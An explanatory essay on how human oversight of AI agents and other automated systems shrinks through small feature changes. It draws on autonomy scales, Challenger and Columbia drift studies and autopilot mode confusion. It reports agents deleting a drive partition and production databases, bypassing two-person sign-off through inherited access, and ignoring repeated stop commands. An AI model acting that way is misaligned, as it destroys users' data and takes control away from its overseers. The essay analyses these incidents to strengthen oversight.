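# How human oversight of automated systems erodes through small feature changes

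## What human oversight is and how it can shrink

Human oversight of an automated system is a person's real ability to see what the system does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Researchers have studied it for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act now requires it for high-risk AI systems. An organisation can end oversight at once by removing the supervisor, but oversight can also shrink through a series of small changes, none of which looks like a decision to supervise less.

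The first version of a software tool that edits files and runs commands on its user's computer might ask before every action. Users find the questions tiresome, so the next version adds a "don't ask again" button. A later update saves those answers as rules, so a yes given in one project still applies in another months later. The tool then becomes good enough to work for an hour at a time instead of pausing after each step. Finally, the company ships it with most of the questions turned off, and users who want them back have to find the setting. Each change answers a real complaint, and someone at the company approves each one. By the end, the user no longer decides on every action and instead sees a summary after the job is finished.

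A tool of this kind is an AI agent, which is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. The question in the first version is a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve one action before the agent takes it. An allow rule is a saved setting that approves a whole class of actions in advance. The default is the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing, so it applies to everyone who never opens the settings menu. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding or approving.

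Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable an agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a program that can use only a calculator has a lot if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds a governance scheme on the same distinction, in which an assessment of capability informs the permitted level of autonomy but does not determine it. Morris and colleagues (2023), whose scale is summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), tie capability and autonomy more closely and expect higher autonomy to come with more general AI. These positions are partly compatible, since better models make long unattended runs worthwhile but somebody still has to allow them. In the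 example above, only the longer runs depended on a better tool, while the button, the saved rules and the new default changed what the tool was allowed to do.

### What effective oversight requires

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people, whom it trains and expects to monitor the system and intervene. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An approval button alone does not meet this standard.

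In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) hold that oversight is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, the system and the likely results of stepping in. The third is self-control, which includes staying attentive to the task, and the fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues concede that the boundaries of these conditions are vague, because what counts as sufficient knowledge or power varies with the setting. The conditions still explain how a company can employ an overseer without having effective oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) uses a legal scholar's term, "liability sponge", for an overseer in that position, who absorbs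 the blame for failures that he or she could not realistically have prevented.

### Before, during and after an action

What an overseer can achieve depends on when they step in. Someone who must approve an action beforehand can prevent it. Someone watching the action can stop it partway if they notice the fault quickly enough. Someone reviewing it afterwards can repair some of the damage and change the next run.

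*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and defend software, describes people drifting from "in the loop", where they approve each action, to "on the loop", where they monitor a stream of actions, and finally out of the loop, where they read a summary. The paper gives speed as one cause. When a system can patch a security flaw in seconds, human approval is the slowest part of the process and a likely candidate for removal.

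The harm from this drift depends on whether anyone can undo the action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents by what went wrong between people and AI systems. In one, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear the cache of a single project, but it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Because attempts at recovery largely failed, reviewing the deletion afterward could not have replaced asking the user first.

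Later review also has its uses. In a medical example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, while a safety officer looks for patterns across many patients. Some faults, such as unequal treatment of different groups, appear only across many cases. An organisation that moves effort from approval to review therefore changes which faults it can catch, and it may catch some that it would have missed before.

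### Scales of autonomy

The oldest scale of automation still in common use comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. The version paraphrased below is a later one, from the *Automation* chapter of a 2003 US Federal Aviation Administration design standard.

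| Level | What the system does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The whole task |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Acts once the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a limited time | A veto |
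| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Review afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Review, for those who ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it | Review of whatever it reports |
| 10 | Acts alone | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator has left the room, the system doesn't act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The change looks minor because the same person sees the same proposed action on the same screen.

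A single scale of automation does not show which part of the work the machine has taken over, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and much less so at another. For example, a coding agent may read every file in a project unprompted but still ask before changing one. Automating the early stages can weaken oversight even when a person still makes the final choice through the same approval step, because the user may take in less information, or take it in less deeply, as the FAA standard warns.

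Feng and colleagues describe the autonomy of AI agents by the user's role, and illustrate each role with the same agent and the same request, a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the work and the agent helps on demand, suggesting search terms or summarising a page. A collaborator edits a shared plan, splits the tasks with the agent and can take over its work at any point. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads, but may have no way to take control directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a login screen, or needs sign-off on a consequential step. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The consultant and approver roles are close: the agent may ask a consultant what the report should look like, but it asks an approver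 to accept a format it has already picked.

The user's role can change within a single product, so a buyer who asks how autonomous the product is needs to specify the stage of use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five roles to 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Business platforms tended to leave the user as operator or collaborator while designing an agent. Once deployed, the agent often started in response to an incoming email or a database change and ran with the user as consultant, approver or observer. On HubSpot's platform, approval of actions was the default when a user created an agent, but agents that started automatically could work in the background without it.

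Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that descriptions of the user's changing role leave out the mental work that each change brings. To approve an agent's work well, a person must understand its goal, its plan, what it has already done and what might go wrong next, usually without having followed the work. This is demanding, even though an approver sounds less busy than a collaborator. The objection is strong, and it limits what any scale can establish, because a level describes only the role that a design assigns to a person, and whether the person can perform that role has to be tested separately.

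### Authority, practical ability and awareness

When oversight shrinks, people can lose the formal authority to decide, the practical ability to intervene, or the awareness that control has moved. These losses often occur together, but they have different causes and leave different evidence.

Formal authority is the right to say yes or no. In the opening example, the allow rules and the new default removed it one class of actions at a time. People can also lose it when an agent inherits someone's access. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, assigned the coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and so, according to Wang and colleagues, bypassed the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, and a service in mainland China went down for roughly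 13 hours. The two-person rule was still in force, but it did not stop an agent that had the engineer's privileges.

A person's practical ability to oversee a system depends on time, information and skill, and they can lose any of these while keeping every formal right. A firm called PocketOS had too little time to intervene when a coding agent in the editor Cursor deleted the firm's production database and backups in about nine seconds. A user who asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to tidy a desktop lacked information. The user could not see which files the agent was removing, and lost a folder with some 15 years of family photographs. People also need a working means of stopping the system. When an agent built on the OpenClaw software began deleting the email of a director of alignment at Meta, she sent it repeated stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the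 time she reached her computer to end the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of them the agent was working with high autonomy. These incidents come from reports by journalists and others, so the counts don't measure how common such failures are in ordinary use.

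Skill erodes more slowly. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may worsen the problems with human operators that designers had hoped to remove. Operators remain responsible for abnormal conditions, but as automation takes over the routine work, they get less of the practice they need for when it fails. The FAA standard addresses this risk by requiring that a system not depend so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has eroded, that its users can no longer recover safely from an emergency.

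Loss of awareness means that people are wrong about who or what is in control. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database used an access token that the firm held for managing internet domains. Nothing about the token's stated purpose revealed that it could also be used to destroy production data. Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, so it still had access that the owners had formally withdrawn. Ordinary product design can cause the same confusion. Staufer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Agent uses one chat window both to answer questions and to act on websites, and its users may not foresee which request will set off a real transaction.

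The loss of awareness does the most to make the other losses last. An engineer can ask for a lost sign-off to be restored, and a pilot can practise a rusty skill, but neither will do so while believing that nothing has changed.

### Delegation and unassessed loss

Less human involvement does not necessarily make a system less safe. Feng and colleagues think the risks of full autonomy outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they also describe situations in which a person's intervention makes the result worse, for example when the material is too complex for the user to follow. Fewer manual approvals also do not always mean less supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users of agents approved actions automatically more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often, and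 a count of permission prompts would miss those interruptions.

A reduction in oversight is delegation, rather than loss, if someone chose the resulting arrangement and tested it as a whole. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes how to delegate deliberately. A person approves the agent's decisions at first, and the agent receives more responsibility as it performs reliably within stated limits. Monitoring, audit records and the means to reverse its actions stay in place. The maker of the tool in the opening example could have reached its final design this way, by deciding to build an agent that works for an hour with the prompts off, testing that combination on realistic tasks, and measuring how soon users noticed a mistake and whether they could undo it. If the maker instead compared each release only with the one before, it would ship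 an identical product without ever having examined the cumulative change, which is the total difference between the current system and the last version someone reviewed in full.

Older engineering practice already outlines the remedy. The FAA standard requires designers to examine the overall impact of automation before introducing it, and to test new components with the complete system. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with specific tools in a specific environment. If the developer added a tool that can alter a database, the certificate would become void and the developer would have to apply again. Minor updates would qualify for a faster renewal based on the previous approval. This is reasonable for any single update, but a long enough series of minor updates could make an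 agent very different from the version the outside body tested.

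## Why reviewing each change on its own misses the total

A release process normally compares a new version of a system with the version it will replace. This is a sensible way to find what an update broke, because people know how the old version behaves and the list of differences is short. It works less well as a check on human oversight, because each new version becomes the baseline for the next comparison once it ships. Reviewers can judge every change correctly and still never assess how much oversight has changed in total.

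Reviewers can instead compare every later version with a fixed, fully reviewed one. Aviation regulators already apply a similar rule to modified aircraft, and simple arithmetic shows how it can lead to different decisions than step-by-step review.

### The arithmetic of small cuts

The numbers here are illustrative. A company has fully reviewed one version of an AI agent, and each of the next ten releases cuts the share of actions that a person sees by 10% from the previous release. Under the company's rule, a release passes if it cuts that share by no more than 15% from the previous release. The last column of the table applies a different rule, which allows a total cut of up to 30% from the fully reviewed version.

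| Release | Share of the original oversight left | Cut since the last release (limit 15%) | Total cut since the reference (limit 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10%, passes | 10%, passes |
| 2 | 81% | 10%, passes | 19%, passes |
| 3 | 73% | 10%, passes | 27%, passes |
| 4 | 66% | 10%, passes | 34%, fails |
| 7 | 48% | 10%, passes | 52%, fails |
| 10 | 35% | 10%, passes | 65%, fails |

All ten releases comfortably meet the company's rule, but only 35% of the original share remains after the last one. Comparing each release with the fixed reference would have stopped the fourth.

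Tightening the first rule doesn't solve the problem. If each release removes a fraction c of the remaining oversight, the share left after n releases is (1 − c)ⁿ, which keeps shrinking however small c is. At 5% per release, more than half the oversight is gone after 14 releases, or about three months for a product that ships weekly. Even at 1% a week, only 59% is left after a year. A limit on each release therefore slows the loss of oversight but doesn't limit the total. It also encourages splitting large changes, because the company accepts three releases that together cut the share by 27% but would reject a single release that did the same.

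Percentages can also hide growth in volume. If an agent takes 100 actions a day and a person reviews 90% of them, 10 go unreviewed. If the agent later takes 1,000 actions a day and the person reviews 80%, 200 go unreviewed. The reviewed share has fallen by about a ninth, which is within the 15% limit, but the number of unreviewed actions has risen twentyfold. The reviewer also has less time for each action. In an eight-hour day, 90 reviews allow more than five minutes each, while 800 allow 36 seconds. These figures don't account for approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many routine requests. Some of this growth can happen without a release, because customers can use the agent more.

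Measuring oversight by the share of actions reviewed also gives the same weight to reading a file and deleting a database. A company could keep 95% of actions under review and still lose most of its protection if the other 5% included the deletions.

### Features that are harmless separately

The table counts the oversight lost in each release separately, but features also interact. Suppose a coding agent gains three features over a few months. One lets the user set an allow rule for the project's test scripts. Another is a tool for writing new scripts. The third extends the agent's longest run from ten minutes to four hours. The allow rule is fairly safe while only people write the scripts, and the writing tool is fairly safe while a person approves each script before it runs. Once the agent has both, it can write a script and run it under an approval that the user gave with other scripts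 in mind. With the longer run, the user may not look at the screen for hours.

The reviewer of the last of these releases could notice the problem, since all the parts are in place by then. But a reviewer who looks only at what changed sees a new time limit, which grants no permission to do anything. A company also can't test every combination of features. Three features form four combinations of two or more, and ten features form 1,013. It is more practical to test the whole product periodically on realistic work.

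*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) maps the decisions that led to the capsizing of a ferry at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ship carried too many passengers, all of which made it less stable. Managers had transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and the crew worked under time pressure with a changed docking procedure. The people who made these decisions worked in different departments and firms, and each was trying to save money or time. Whether any one decision was safe depended on the others, which none of them could see from their own position.

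Rasmussen also explains why such decisions tend to push the same way, although a real series might include some releases that add oversight, unlike the ten in the table. He compared everyday variation in work to the random movement of gas molecules, but with two steady pressures acting on it. Managers push for lower costs and workers for less effort, so practice moves towards the boundary of safe operation. Safety campaigns push back only for as long as someone keeps them up. In a system with several layers of protection, weakening one has no visible effect, so nobody learns that the margin has shrunk. The same pressures apply to permission prompts, which take users' time on every run but help only on the rare occasions when they catch something.

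### Why nobody chooses the total

Users who accept each release may not have consented to the combined result. The economist Alfred Kahn described how this can happen in his 1966 essay *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. His example, as retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which ran in all weathers but was slow and uncomfortable. People travelled by car, bus or plane when they could and took the train when they had to. The line could not cover its costs and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of the commuters. They had chosen how to travel one trip at a time, and nobody had ever asked them whether Ithaca should have a railway.

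Kahn suggested asking each Ithaca resident how much he or she would pledge every year to keep the railway line open, and comparing the answers with what residents actually spent on tickets. If the pledges are higher, the closure was a loss that the daily choices had concealed. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to show users the first and tenth versions side by side and ask whether they would have accepted the change in one step. The company has less excuse than Ithaca's travellers for missing the total, because no traveller could add up everybody's trips, whereas a company that ships ten releases makes all ten decisions itself and keeps the records.

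The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea in 1982 to the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts. Almost half of them disappeared between 1950 and 1970 as owners converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses. No authority had planned the loss, and the public might well have opposed it if anyone had asked. Someone reviewing the permits one at a time would miss the total loss, which a comparison with a 1950 survey would show at once.

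Some changes happen without a release. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines why two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Snook blames what he calls practical drift, the slow separation of practice from written procedure. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work, the adaptation causes no trouble, and repetition makes it legitimate. This becomes dangerous when units that have drifted separately must suddenly depend on each other, because each still expects the others to follow the written rules. Similarly, a team that saves broad allow rules to meet a deadline and never removes them has reduced oversight without any update from the company, and the company's release notes would not show it.

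### How a safety standard moves

The physicist Richard Feynman recorded a moving standard in detail while he served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, followed the rule by which NASA certified turbine blades in the main engines' high-pressure fuel pump:

1. NASA seems to have started from the FAA's practice. Before an engine could fly for a given time, two sample engines each had to run for twice that time without failure.
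2. Because engineers kept replacing major parts of the engines, NASA applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines.
3. Inspectors then found cracks in the blades, the earliest at 1,375 seconds of running time, adjusted to full power. The FAA counts a crack as a failure, so a safety factor of two would have limited the blades to about 690 seconds. NASA set the limit at 1,375.
4. Defenders of that limit pointed to one pump that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack. Half of that is 1,900, which made 1,375 look cautious. Two other pumps that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.
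5. Finally, officials argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. By that definition, no engine had ever failed.

Feynman conceded that the last argument might be correct, since cracks may grow too slowly to break a blade during a single flight, but he objected that nobody knew this well enough to rely on it. By the end, NASA had changed both the required margin and the meaning of "failure", and it could still say it had not abandoned its criteria.

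The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), gave this process its usual name, the normalization of deviance. She studied the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any erosion, yet hot gas kept eroding the seals. After the first case, engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and they judged later cases against the ones they had already accepted. Vaughan concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. If she is right, hiring honest reviewers is not enough to protect an organisation.

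Another shuttle, Columbia, broke up in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank had struck a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had handled foam much as it had handled the O-rings. The board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared the agency's accumulated experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold ever larger deviations. Engineers examined the foam strikes one at a time, and nothing went wrong on the launches in between. In October 2002 an unusually large piece of foam hit a booster rocket. Managers gave this event a lower classification than earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank, and they eventually moved the deadline for a fix to after Columbia's flight.

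Every NASA launch went through four levels of review, in meetings where engineers were supposed to challenge one another's conclusions. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their data and analysis, so each level began from what the level below had concluded. She calls this structural secrecy, although nobody was hiding anything. An AI company that adds a second approver to each release may gain little if both approvers read the same summary of what has changed since last week.

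Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) extends the argument to regulators and other bodies outside the organisation. Dekker holds that complex systems can fail even when no component was broken at the start, and that the institutions meant to stop the drift can contribute to it by approving each step. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a screw mechanism in the tail wore out for lack of grease. The interval between greasings had grown from around 300 flight hours to 2,550 through a series of extensions, each of which seemed small compared with the previous interval.

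### The charge of hindsight

One objection to these theories is that all but Kahn's grew largely out of disasters. An investigator who works backwards from an accident will nearly always find a standard that somebody relaxed, because most long-lived organisations have relaxed some. Warnings also look clearer to someone who knows the outcome. The objection applies especially to Rasmussen's theory, because if defences decay without visible effect, an accident confirms the theory and years without one don't count against it.

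The shuttle record partly answers the objection that such cases are picked because they ended badly. All three main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Feynman studied them to find out whether the weaknesses he had seen in the booster programme existed elsewhere at NASA, so the turbine blades were not picked for that reason. NASA also grounded the shuttle for other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, sometimes for months. It stopped for dangers that looked clear at the time and kept flying with the ambiguous ones, as one would expect from Vaughan's theory.

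Vaughan worked for the Columbia accident board and wrote the chapter that draws the parallel with Challenger. The chapter is careful and sets out to describe the foam strikes as engineers saw them before the accident. But she was applying her own theory, so the chapter should count for less than the same finding from an outsider. Columbia would otherwise look like even better evidence, since the accident came seven years after she published her account of Challenger.

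Computer simulation can study drift without starting from an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* (2017) turns Rasmussen's diagram into a working model of an organisation under pressure to perform better, and the model reproduces the drift he described. This shows that his conclusion follows from his assumptions, but not how many real organisations meet those assumptions.

All this work lacks a count of the organisations that loosened a standard in small steps and came to no harm. Without that count, nobody can say how dangerous drift usually is. This gap does not affect the arithmetic in the table, which shows that step-by-step review does not measure the total but leaves open whether the total is harmful.

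### Gradual expansion as earned trust

The combined effect of the changes may be acceptable. Giving a system more freedom in small steps is also the sensible way to find out whether it can be trusted with it. A company that removed all of an agent's approval requirements in one release would learn about its mistakes all at once, while a company that never relaxed any would have people approving trivial actions indefinitely. The companion report on agents in the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends graduated autonomy for this reason. Developers should relax approval requirements when an agent's measured performance supports it, not by default. The organisations that use the agent should decide in advance what would make them expand or restrict its freedom.

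Experience can justify more confidence, as Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines show. The engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. They became more reliable because engineers found faults and fixed them. Even so, Feynman put the chance of an unknown fault occurring in an engine on a given mission at about one in 500, while NASA's managers put the total chance of engine failure at one in 100,000.

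A clean record is easy to overrate. Before the Challenger accident, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. A vehicle that fails on one flight in 50 has a 62% chance of completing 24 flights safely, and one that fails on one flight in ten still has an 8% chance. Similarly, if a software agent completes 1,000 reviewed actions without a serious error, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is still about three per 1,000, provided that the actions are independent and alike. At 1,000 actions a day, that rate would mean about three serious errors a day.

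The conditions behind an agent's record matter as much as the record's length. When a person approves each action, they stop some mistakes before they happen, so a clean record reflects both the agent and the reviewer. To judge the agent alone, the company also has to count the refusals and corrections. A record from ten-minute runs with two tools is also weak evidence of how the agent will perform in four-hour runs with six.

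### Evidence that separates trust from drift

Earned autonomy and drift can look identical on paper, since both can be a series of small releases, each with an approval and a good record behind it. One difference an outsider can check is when the criteria were set. A company that is building trust writes down what the agent must achieve before it collects the results. With drift, the criteria can change afterward, as they did at NASA when the definition of a failed turbine blade changed after the cracks appeared.

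Another sign of a working review process is that it sometimes reduces an agent's autonomy as well as expanding it. Amazon Web Services, in guidance that the Singapore Consensus cites, describes systems that automatically lose autonomy when a security event occurs. If a company has expanded its agent's permissions twenty times and never withdrawn any, either the agent has performed remarkably well or the process has no way to refuse an expansion. Reviewers can find out which by asking what result would have led to a refusal, and whether anyone looked for it.

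It also matters whether a team can explain its results. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers knew what was happening to the O-rings and the foam but never understood why. A team that can explain why an agent's error rate fell has grounds to expect the improvement to last under new conditions, but a recent lack of problems isn't enough on its own.

People may become worse at catching errors while the agent makes fewer of them, so the company needs to test its overseers as well as the agent. It also needs to compare the overseers' results with those from the fixed reference rather than with last month's.

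The same comparison could settle part of the dispute about hindsight. Researchers would need a large set of products, most of them accident-free, that had changed in many small steps. They would put the current version of each product through the full review that its first version passed. If nearly all the products passed, step-by-step review would be good enough for most purposes, and much of the literature on drift would describe unlucky exceptions. If many failed, researchers could measure the lost oversight before anyone was hurt.

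## Aircraft autopilots: more modes, less awareness of them

Over several decades, each automated feature added to airliners took a task from the pilots and gave them something new to monitor. An autopilot that holds height and heading saves the pilot from making constant small corrections. On airliners such as the Boeing 707 and 727, the crew navigated by tuning a radio to a ground station, checking by ear that it was the right one, and setting a course for the autopilot to follow. Pilots sometimes set the wrong frequency. People regarded this as a navigation error rather than an automation error, even though the autopilot was flying the plane, according to *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a joint body of US regulators, industry and researchers.

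Later equipment took over more of the work. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, usually to hold a speed the pilot has chosen. Pilots type a route, including altitudes and speeds, into the flight management computer, which can guide the aircraft from takeoff to landing. The computer changes modes by itself during the flight. A mode is a state of an automated system that determines how it responds to a given input.

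| Addition | Task that left the pilot | What the pilot has to monitor instead |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot holding height and heading | Constant small corrections | Whether it is on, and following the right height and course |
| Autothrottle | Moving the thrust levers to hold speed | Whether it is controlling speed, and at what target |
| Flight management computer | Tuning radio stations and working out each descent | Whether the typed route is correct and the aircraft can follow it |
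| Automatic mode changes | Deciding when to switch modes | Which mode is active, and what it will do next |

At the same time, pilots lost some of the cues they had relied on. On other airliners, the thrust levers move as the autothrottle works, so a pilot with a hand on them can feel it. On the Airbus A320, the levers stay still, and the pilot reads the change from the displays. Airbus suggested that moving levers can mislead because they show only the commanded thrust. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), a report by a team the FAA formed, left the question open because it found no agreement on how much feedback pilots need.

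The same team listed five modes that pilots could use for a descent. Of the airlines that commented on the number of modes, none used or needed all of them, but each mode was wanted by at least one airline. Manufacturers could therefore justify each mode they added, but pilots had to learn a combination that no airline had asked for. Cockpit alarms multiplied in a similar way, as regulators required many of them after particular accidents. The FAA team worried that several could sound at once and confuse a crew that needed to act quickly.

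### How a crew loses track of the mode

Mode confusion occurs when a pilot is wrong about which mode is active. In the simplest case, one control has two meanings. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes a cockpit in which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle through the same display. On that display, 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, 2.5 degrees means descending about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who mistakes the mode could descend four times as fast as intended. According to the FAA team, some people believe this resemblance played a major role in the crash of an A320 at Strasbourg in 1992.

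A system can also change mode without a command to do so. Sarter and Woods explain how this contributed to the crash of another A320, at Bangalore in 1990. As the plane came within 200 feet of the height that the pilots had set, the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off. The pilot then set a lower height. Normally a pilot also has to pull the knob to start a new descent, but during levelling off, setting the lower height was enough to activate a mode called open descent. In this mode the engines go to idle and the autopilot maintains speed by pointing the nose down. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover. Sarter and Woods can only infer what the pilot knew, but it is clear that turning the knob had a different effect because the autopilot had just changed mode on its own.

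Losing track of the mode was less dangerous with earlier automation, which had few modes, changed them only on command, and usually made a mistake obvious quickly. The pilot generally had to act on the mistake before any harm could follow. With a flight management computer, harm can follow even if the pilot does nothing, because the computer carries out long sequences by itself.

Mode changes appear on the displays but are easy to miss. On some Boeing aircraft, a label changes from "VNAV PTH" to "VNAV SPD" when the plane's speed strays too far from its target during a planned descent. The crew has to work out from this label that the plane will probably miss its next altitude restriction. The FAA team found that pilots tended to notice unexpected automation when the aircraft did something odd, rather than from the display, which would have shown it earlier. Some automated functions have no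 mode label, as with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots on a simulated flight with planted problems. During an aborted takeoff, 13 of them failed to disconnect the autothrottle because they did not realise it was controlling the thrust. Two of the 13 could describe the settings correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but did not use it in time. Only four pilots managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said he had followed the procedure without understanding what the system was doing. In another test, controllers told the pilots to leave an automatic approach to avoid a collision. Fourteen pilots believed that at least one wrong method would switch off the approach mode.

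The results show that qualified pilots can hold full authority over a system without knowing what it is doing. They don't show how often such errors occur on ordinary flights, because the researchers chose these situations to expose gaps in understanding. The later journal paper, *How in the world did we ever get into that mode* (1995), blames designers who add modes without helping operators handle the mental work those modes create.

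### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 of the South Korean airline Asiana struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014):

1. The crew accepted an instruction to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. They managed the descent badly and were well above the proper path when they reached that point.
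2. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change speed, which takes the plane towards whatever height the crew has set. The trade publication AIN, in *Asiana 214*, gives that height as 3,000 feet. The plane was lower than this, so it began to climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This made the autothrottle change to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.
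4. The pilot then pointed the nose down. At 500 feet the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, so for a moment that reading looked right. But the engines were still at idle, and the plane was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing.
5. At about 200 feet they noticed that they were too low and too slow. They did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the plane could no longer climb away.

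The pilot flying, an airline captain training on the 777, told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to maintain the proper speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014). In most circumstances it would have. The 777 could even engage its autothrottle automatically when the speed fell too low, but this feature did not work in HOLD mode, and the NTSB found that the pilot misunderstood it.

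The cockpit displays showed both the change to HOLD and the falling speed. The guidance lights beside the runway showed three red lights and then four as the plane sank below its path. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change. The pilot flying had not announced the mode he selected, although Asiana's procedures required it, and the instructor beside him was probably busy with the flaps. The plane's low-speed alert, designed for cruising flight, came too late to help so close to the ground.

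An informal habit at Asiana also removed a chance of recovery. On visual approaches, pilots turned off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turned one back on for the monitoring pilot. On Flight 214, the two switches were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the crew's handling of the descent and speed. Contributing factors included fatigue, poor supervision by the instructor, and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately. This ranking is reasonable, since a proper check of the airspeed would have revealed the problem in any mode. But the crew's mistake also involved a loss of awareness. Until the last few seconds, they could have corrected the speed by pushing the thrust levers forward,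 but the pilot flying didn't because he thought the autothrottle was controlling it.

### Two official studies, 17 years apart

The FAA had received a warning about this kind of confusion long before. It set up its 1996 team after an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, killing 264 people. The crew and the autopilot had been making opposing control inputs. The team included specialists from the FAA, NASA, European aviation authorities and American universities. They reviewed accident reports, incident reports and research, and met airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations, but did no experiments. They examined aircraft from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker, and heard concerns about mode awareness for every type they examined. Their report made 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament.

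This method could show that the problem affected more than one manufacturer's aircraft, but not how common it was. People repeatedly told the team that a feature must be safe because it had never caused an accident, an argument that would excuse almost any small change. The team replied that most accidents have precursors, such as errors that crews catch in time or difficulties that recur in training, and urged the industry to track those as well.

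The PARC/CAST group had much more data for its 2013 update. It classified 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary incident reports, and interviewed 11 airlines, six manufacturers and a training organisation. It also had trained observers' summaries of 9,155 ordinary flights. The group found mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents and manual flying errors in more than 60%. In more than half of the accidents, investigators had found that the pilots were "out of the control loop" and unprepared to take over. Some accidents fell into more than one of these categories. The percentages don't apply to accidents in general, because the group only included accidents relevant to how crews manage an aircraft's flight path.

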